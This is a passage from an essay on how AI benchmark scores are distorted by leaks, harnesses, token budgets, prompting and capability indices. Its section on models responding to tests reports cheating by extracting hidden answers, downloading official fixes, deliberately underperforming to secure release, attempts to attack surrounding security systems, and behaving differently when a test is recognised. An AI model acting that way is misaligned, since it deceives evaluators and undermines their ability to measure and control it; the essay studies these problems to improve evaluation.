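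OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, has exclusive access to some of its problems, and makes the model with the record score on Tier 4. That isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a developer could benefit just from reading them, because it would know what kind of mathematics to train its models on. The fairest comparison with a rival's model would use only the problems OpenAI can't see, which would leave even fewer than the 43 in Tier 4.

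Keeping problems private also makes errors harder to find. Anyone could check the public part of SWE-bench Pro, and at least one person outside OpenAI did. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so outsiders can't audit the rest. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was in use for almost a year before the correction.

*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a way to keep a test secret until it is run and open it to scrutiny afterwards. Contributors would submit new tasks, which the organisers would seal. Developers would hand over a finished system before seeing any task, and the organisers would run all the systems under the same conditions and then publish everything. A developer couldn't try 27 variants on the test and publish the best, and anyone could look for errors once the results were out. This seems the best available design for comparing A and B, provided both developers agree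 to take part and somebody pays for a new set of tasks each time.

Replacing items regularly has a similar benefit, but evaluators must also test the old version on the new items. Otherwise, B's higher score may only mean that this month's items were easier. Where replacement is too expensive, a leaderboard can at least limit how much developers learn about the hidden items by resubmitting, though this does not protect against leaks. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) recommends the Ladder algorithm, which reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin.

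Audits are useful for both public and private tests, and AI has made them cheaper, but the auditors often have a stake in the result. OpenAI's models were among those that lost marks because of the faulty tests, so the company gained from showing that some of their failures weren't real. The independent check of SWE-bench Pro supports much of what OpenAI found, though its estimate is lower. The person who did that check reported the faults to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories during the test.

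## Why the same model can get very different scores

Two testers can run the same model on the same tasks and publish very different scores, even if the answer key is correct and no items have leaked. Each tester has to choose a harness, the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, and a token budget. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. The score depends on these choices as well as on the model, but leaderboards usually list it under the model's name alone.

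### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal, and they score higher if they use fewer moves. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, lists the scores and costs for two harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

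| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary.

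The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is still large at the same setting, at 36 points for "max" and 45 for "high". Whether Astra benefits from thinking harder also depends on the harness. Changing the effort moves its score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about three in the Adapter.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With two settings enabled to address these problems, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used a sixth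 as many output tokens.

ARC Prize says the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its own company built for it. The Adapter result is the better guide to Astra's capability, and it matters more to customers who use Astra through OpenAI's products, because those products have both features switched on. But the Standard score of 62.7 per cent does measure how well Astra copes when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage that, though human players didn't have to, because they kept their memories between moves.

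Comparing models' scores from different harnesses mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the widely shared figures, which TNW had also published, were 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. When both used the Standard harness, Astra led by 55 points rather than 92. Astra was clearly better in both comparisons, but 37 points of the advertised improvement came from changing its harness.

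### The same harness, or the best one for each

There are two defensible ways to compare versions A and B. If S(A, h) is A's score with harness h, a tester can use one harness for both and report

S(B, h) − S(A, h),

or find the best harness for each version and report

max S(B, h) − max S(A, h).

The two methods can disagree because a harness may suit one version of a model better than another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three harnesses that programmers use. Two of the models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, V4.1-Flash. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified each solved, with repeated runs listed separately.

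| | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21, 23 | 24, 23 | +1.5 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 21, 20 | −1.5 |
| OpenCode | 19 | 27, 27 | +8 |

So the new version looks slightly better, slightly worse or much better, depending on the harness. If each version gets its best harness, the gain is five tasks. Some of this variation is surely noise, since Liu and Han calculate that a set of 45 tasks would reveal a difference of a dozen points between harnesses only about half the time. But the pattern was similar for another pair of models on a set of 445 tasks. Qwen3.8-27B beat Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by about eight points in two harnesses and by 3.5 in OpenCode, which didn't continue the newer model's answers when they hit the output length limit.

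A shared harness makes the comparison easy to repeat, but it can lower a new version's score just because that version works differently from the old one. Choosing the best harness for each version avoids this, provided the testers try equally hard with both. But it also brings back the selection problem, because the best of several harnesses may have scored highest just by chance.

METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, splits its tasks into two sets to deal with selection. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set. They also check whether the model had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, which helps explain why few testers do it.

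### How much the harness usually matters

Astra's gap is unusually large, and researchers disagree about what size is typical. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code. It argues that such differences are routinely much larger than the two to four points that papers present as progress. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for a Qwen model.

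Liu and Han object that most of these comparisons ran each combination only once. They therefore repeated runs of the same model in the same harness, and compared the differences between harnesses with the differences between repeats. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, and so did repeating the run. On the larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of 12 comparisons between harnesses. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models, although Claude Code supplies long instructions and many tools while mini-SWE-agent supplies one tool.

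Other recent results support the same conclusion. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), differences between tasks explain 32 per cent of the variation in success, compared with 2.7 per cent for differences between models and 0.3 per cent for differences between harnesses. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three leading models ranked in the same order in three harness settings.

The very large gaps seem to appear when a harness leaves out something the model relies on, such as Astra's earlier reasoning or the rest of a truncated answer. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one. Among harnesses that work properly with a given model, the choice probably matters much less. A large improvement measured with such harnesses is therefore less likely to be due to the choice of harness, but an effect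 of two to five points is still enough to produce or hide B's two-point lead over A.

The choice of harness affects token use and cost more reliably than it affects success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that success rates differed by up to eight points, while tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes two combinations of model and harness for web browsing that differed by two points in accuracy but cost $171 and $1,577 to test. For most customers, a two-point gain at nine times the cost would not be an upgrade.

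### Bigger budgets and more attempts

If a tester stops a model too early, the score reflects the model's speed as much as its ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied this in the most detail. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models use much more inference compute than testers normally allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain |
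|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Scores on the two programming benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, multiplying the budget by more than 600 made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when feedback is weak or missing.

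Allowing several attempts has a separate effect. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 20 per cent chance of success per attempt scores 20 per cent with one attempt and 67 per cent with five, if one correct attempt is enough. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers within one run and counted the run as a success if any answer was right. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised scores by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they weren't.

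Some scores give a model credit if any of its answers to a question is correct. Such a score can greatly overstate how well the model works in everyday use, because most users can't tell the model which answer is right. On HealthBench, models sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. This kind of score is more relevant to a hacker, who loses little from a failed attack and can easily tell when one succeeds.

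Token budgets also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. This is the model's time horizon. For the leading models, it was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget. In another post, AISI says it keeps the 2.5-million limit so that results stay comparable over time, but acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing each generation of models over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve, which seems better than reporting the result at either budget alone.

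A single long run costs little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. At that average, five attempts at each task in a 71-task suite, the size McFadyen and colleagues used, would cost about $3,550. But each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points, so each equal gain costs twice as much as the last. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

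Cost can be an obstacle for other tests. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, and left one model out of a web-browsing benchmark because they expected testing that model alone to cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that the cost per task on that leaderboard's version of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 8 cents to $32.

More reasoning effort or a larger token budget doesn't always raise a model's score. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81 per cent of the hacking tasks it failed, yet did hardly any better with a much larger budget. So a model that fails after running out of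 tokens wouldn't necessarily have succeeded with more.

### The work of getting a good performance

Elicitation is testers' term for the effort to get the best out of a model. It includes choosing a harness and a budget, and wording the prompts. AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed it so strictly that it withheld correct answers it had already found. They also compared harnesses built for one benchmark with a general-purpose harness. The specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce published research.

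Some effective prompts are hard to foresee. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on questions it had to answer without written reasoning. It scored 77.1 per cent on competition mathematics. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question, with a sentence explaining that they were filler, raised that score by 12.4 points. On a test of strategic reasoning, adding the numbers from 1 to 10 lowered the score by 14.2 points. A tester who didn't think to add meaningless numbers would have underestimated Astra's mathematical ability, and nobody knows how many similar tricks remain undiscovered.

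### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model can do a task if some combination of harness, budget and prompt makes it succeed. One genuine success is enough to show this, though testers may need more to rule out luck or a leaked answer. Showing that a model can't do the task would require trying every combination, which nobody can do.

Statistics can limit one part of the uncertainty. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate consistent with this at 95 per cent confidence is

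1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all five attempts at a task, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its success rate is 45 per cent. After 100 failures and no successes, the limit is about 3 per cent, but at that rate somebody who tries 100 times still has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The limit also applies only to the setup that the testers used. We would learn very little about a model with its memory intact from a million failures with a harness that deletes its memory.

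A new version of a model may solve a task that the old version failed only because it was tested with a better harness or a larger budget. Before claiming that the new version has gained an ability, the developer should retest the old one with the harness and budget that worked for the new one. Companies have little reason to spend money on making last year's model look better, so announcements probably overstate how many abilities are new.

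The conclusion that a model can't do something becomes more plausible with more testing. If several skilled teams try different approaches and the score stops rising as the budget grows, it is rather unlikely that the model has an ability they all missed. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which testers would find by checking whether extra tokens still let the model complete harder tasks. For some leading models, they do. AISI reports that on its simulated network attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

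### Ruling out a dangerous capability

Safety rules often depend on concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which tests are bad at showing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

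On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI based this on preliminary test results and expert opinions, and hadn't yet shown that Astra could do these things. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it also planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

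By 1 September the evidence had changed, and OpenAI now said that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also discovered new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

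These successes are strong evidence because a previously unknown flaw can't have been in the answer key, and a working attack is easy to check. The threshold still leaves room for judgement, because it requires success against "many" systems and OpenAI's detailed examples involve only a browser and an operating system. But the successes show more than any number of failures could have, since if Astra had found nothing, OpenAI would still have had to ask whether its experts had tried hard enough.

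Taking precautions because a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is sensible when a mistake could do serious harm. But as models improve, companies will be unable to rule out more and more capabilities, including some the models don't have. A company that waits for proof, however, risks assuming that a model lacks a capability it has. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, enough to cross a safety threshold.

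### When the model responds to being tested

A model's own behaviour can distort its score, as can the testers' choices. The model may raise its score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring to get credit for work it hasn't done, or lower it by deliberately doing badly, which hides what it can do. It may also detect that it is being tested and act differently from how it would in real use.

Exploiting the scoring is the best documented of these problems. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. When it evaluated Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to successes on tasks of different lengths, so the result depends on whether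 cheating attempts count as successes. METR (2026) gives three estimates of the horizon at 50 per cent success.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong model, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

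METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR judged that Sol was not much more capable than its best rivals, but based this on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

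The same model can cheat more often in some tests than in others. METR thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often it happens, and the environment can too. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from the internet in 71 per cent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access. Removing a shortcut is more reliable than deciding afterwards how to score its use, but testers first have to notice that the shortcut exists.

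Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, since a model that fails on purpose gets the same score as one that can't do the task. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported an example. After OpenAI's model o3 read that a model might not be released if it did too well on a chemistry test, its written reasoning described getting answers wrong on purpose. This shows that a model can deliberately underperform in an artificial situation, but it is little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary evaluations.

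The same study trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. o3's rate of covert actions in the tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Experiments showed that awareness of being tested made covert behaviour less common. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models learning to recognise tests, but Apollo Research and OpenAI couldn't say how much. The study measured honesty rather than ability, so it doesn't show that awareness changes scores in mathematics or programming.

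Researchers usually measure such awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This misses a model that notices the test without writing it down. Models can now work out a lot without written reasoning, as Astra did when it scored 77 per cent on competition mathematics. A model can also remark that it is being tested and then carry on exactly as it would have otherwise, so the remark alone doesn't show that awareness changed its behaviour.

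METR reported that Sol showed substantial awareness of the test environment, and warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. In August and September, OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that gave it a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol had tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately, but a model that had only learned to recognise such tests would also have made no attempts.

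## Putting different models and tests on one scale

Versions A and B were tested on the same 500 tasks. Models released years apart can rarely be compared this way, because testers drop a benchmark once models master it and seldom run old models on its replacement. Even if they did, the scores often wouldn't distinguish the old models from one another. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of model and benchmark.

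The most direct solution is to run old and new models on the same tests. Zhang and colleagues ran about 2,400 newer models on six tests that had already been used on thousands of older ones. They found that, for a given amount of computing power used in training, the best attainable scores stayed fairly stable on four of the tests between mid-2022 and March 2025, while those in mathematics kept rising. This method needs no statistical link between tests, but it works only with models that anyone can download and run, which excludes most of the leading ones. For those, researchers have to link the tests through models that have been run on more than one.

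### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the best-known scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the approach that Ho and colleagues developed. They apply the item response curve to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

score(m, b) = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where

- C_m is the capability of model m;
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, which is the capability that a model needs to score 50 per cent;
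- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

These numbers can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, there are 255 values to estimate. The search doesn't use data on release dates or computing power, so if the results show capability rising over time, the method hasn't assumed it.

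Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. A value of 150 is therefore meaningful only relative to other values on the scale, and a gain of ten points is half the distance between those two models.

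Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives each model a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to qualify, because very low or very high scores barely narrow its range.

METR's time horizons give the scale some outside support. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates account for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of these horizons, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

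### Two tests and three models

A small example shows how much depends on the overlap between tests. Models X and Y took an old test and scored 50 and 80 per cent. Y and a later model, Z, took a new test and scored 20 and 50 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives

C_m − D_b = ln(score/(1 − score))/α_b.

If the old test has a slope of 0.1, Y is 13.9 points above X. We can put X at 100, but Z's position depends on the slope of the new test.

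| Slope of the new test | X | Y | Z | Score X would get on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 113.9 | 141.6 | 11.1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 113.9 | 127.7 | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 113.9 | 120.8 | 1.5% |

Every row fits the four scores perfectly. The three capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes make seven unknowns, and fixing the scale removes two, which leaves five numbers to estimate from only four scores. Z is the best model in every row, but its lead over Y could be twice Y's lead over X, the same size, or half as big.

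Running X on the new test would settle the question if the test were large enough. On a test with 43 problems, like FrontierMath's Tier 4, the three slopes predict about five, three and one correct answers, and chance could easily hide that difference.

The slopes of real tests differ by as much as those in the table. In an example from Epoch AI, WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, has a slope of 0.21. The two are equally difficult on the ECI scale, but a model's capability must rise by about 35 points to raise its expected score from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, and by about 13 points to do so on ARC-AGI.

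The software produces an answer even when the overlap is small. Epoch AI's method assumes that slopes cluster around a typical value, and the result depends more on that assumption when there are fewer scores. New benchmarks have few high scores, so Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest ones. Uncertainty about a model can also be large. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 143.8, with a 90 per cent interval from 140.5 to 157.8. That interval spans more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

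Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the third-party page *Epoch AI*. Globaia reports that METR used Anthropic's version for the benchmark trend in its November 2026 assessment of whether AI research at Anthropic had sped up. Outsiders can't rerun the internal benchmarks, so they can't check how reliably those few scores connect them to the public ones.

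### Models that are good at different things

Even with more overlap, one number can't describe a model whose strengths are uneven. When Ho and colleagues compared their method's predicted scores with the real ones, Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is roughly general capability, and he called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

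A model's place on the index therefore depends partly on which tests people chose to run. If most of a Claude model's scores come from programming tests, it will look better than it would with a fuller set. Developers choose many of the published scores, and Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by adding results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate scales for fields such as mathematics. A model might score 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall, and the two scores together are more informative than either alone. But the choice of weights, which decided whether A or B won on our 500 tasks, still affects the overall index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any model's answers.

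### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The most important claim based on the index is that AI progress nearly doubled in speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, and its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after it. The data start in December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain.

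Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had sped up, using a program that looks for a break in the trend and raises an alarm if the rate has at least doubled. On the real data, it found a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 of their units a year, a factor of 1.95 and so just too small for an alarm. On simulated histories in which progress never sped up, the program raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. An alarm on the real data would therefore have been weak evidence of a speed-up, at most about 2.6 times as likely if progress had sped up as if it hadn't.

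Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is more convincing. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the rest. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for older types. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

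On a fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best. WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers may not have trained their models for, and it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and developers can use the results in training. Epoch AI concedes that progress may not have sped up as much on work that can't be checked this way. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since attainable scores rose most clearly in mathematics.

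By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that leading reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year and leading models of the older type by 6. Errors in the early values probably don't explain the difference. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an interval of 120.8 to 130.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is at 130 by definition. Even if GPT-4 was at the bottom of its interval, the gain between them was about 7 points a year, half the rate for reasoning models.

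The cause and date of the break are less certain. The first reasoning models in the data appeared in September 2024, five months after the supposed break. The trend lines are based on only 23 record-setting models, so the date could easily be off by five months. Developers also began to use more computing power when models answer questions, and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. These changes came too close together for the index to separate their effects.

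### What survives a change of scale

All these rates rely on the assumption that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This follows from assuming that the same S-shaped curve describes both easy and hard benchmarks.

The claim that progress doubled in speed depends on the choice of scale. If every point below 137, roughly where reasoning models begin, counted as 2.3 points, the older models would also have improved by about 14 points a year. The faster trend would disappear, leaving only a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived. Every model would keep its rank, but benchmarks that span 137 would need an oddly shaped curve to fit the same scores. The standard curve is simpler and predicts scores fairly well, which is a good reason to prefer it.

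It is safer to compare dates than distances on the scale, because the date when one kind of model caught up with another stays the same if the scale is stretched, as long as the models stay in the same order. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out in September 2024 with a value of 136.6. No non-reasoning model reached that level until GPT-4.5, at 137.6, more than five months later in February 2025.

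The order can still be wrong. The interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0 and the one for GPT-4.5 from 134.9 to 139.4, so the catch-up might have come earlier or later. In the data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the index with 162.5, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. Their intervals are each about six points wide, so their order is also uncertain. Old scores also change slightly when Epoch AI adds new results and refits the index. Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 in an earlier table and 153.1 in the September data.

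### Ratings from votes

Benchmarks aren't the only way to link models. Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes between pairs of answers into ratings. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. On the scale that chess players use, the chance that model i beats model j is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)),

where R_i and R_j are the ratings. The formula has the same shape as Epoch AI's, with an opponent in place of a benchmark, and again only differences matter. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives ratings of 1797 for Astra and 1762 for Fable 5.1 on the Arena leaderboard for web development in September 2026. A gap of 35 points implies that Astra wins 55 per cent of the time, which would take nearly 800 direct votes to detect reliably. Gaps of 100 and 400 points imply 64 and 91 per cent.

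Two models can get comparable ratings without being compared directly. If P beats Q 64 per cent of the time and Q beats R 64 per cent of the time, the rating system puts P 200 points above R and predicts that P will beat R 76 per cent of the time. That prediction fails if voters like P and R for different reasons, because preferences can then form a cycle, as they did when GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 were judged on three metrics.

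The larger problem is what the votes measure. Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer, friendlier or more neatly laid out. If style gives one of two equally capable models a 30-point advantage, it wins 54 per cent of the time. Since 2024 the site's operators have been able to adjust for this by adding a term to the model:

rating gap that explains the votes = (R_i − R_j) + γ × (style_i − style_j),

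where the style variables include length and formatting, and the data determine γ. This is a sensible correction, though it can remove too much, because some answers are longer for the good reason that they explain more. It also can't correct for features that nobody measures, such as flattery.

The ranking also depends on who votes. Suppose 60 per cent of programmers prefer model A and 60 per cent of everyone else prefer model B. If programmers are 30 per cent of voters, B leads by 8 points. If they are 60 per cent, A leads by 4, although neither model has changed. Collecting more votes from the same mix would make the result look more certain without removing this effect.

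*The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 2025 critique of Chatbot Arena, objected that some large companies could test many versions of a model privately and choose which to publish, as Meta did with its 27 variants. A rating based on 3,000 votes against closely matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so luck alone would make the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions look about 13 points better than it is.

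The operators replied that any developer may submit several versions, and that they publish a score only for the model the developer releases. This policy addresses the problem of lucky scores only if the released version's rating comes from new votes. Even then, testing 27 versions lets a company learn what voters on that site like. The company may end up with a model those voters prefer, but their preference doesn't show that the model has become more capable.

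### When the index itself changes

Many news reports rely on a third kind of scale, which averages a selection of benchmarks. The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis is one of the best known. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* covered two revisions of the index in one week of September 2026.

| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Share of private tests |
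|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | 20% (version 4.1) |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 | 40% |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 | 45% |

Version 4.2 added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which models already scored close to the maximum. Version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench, which covers programming in a command line, and AutomationBench-AA, which covers office automation. Fable's clear lead became a tie within a week, although neither company had released a new model.

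Dropping a saturated test and adding private ones is defensible. Artificial Analysis said it made the changes early because the field was moving too fast to wait for version 5. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than testers have for creating meaningful frontier benchmarks, so further revisions are likely.

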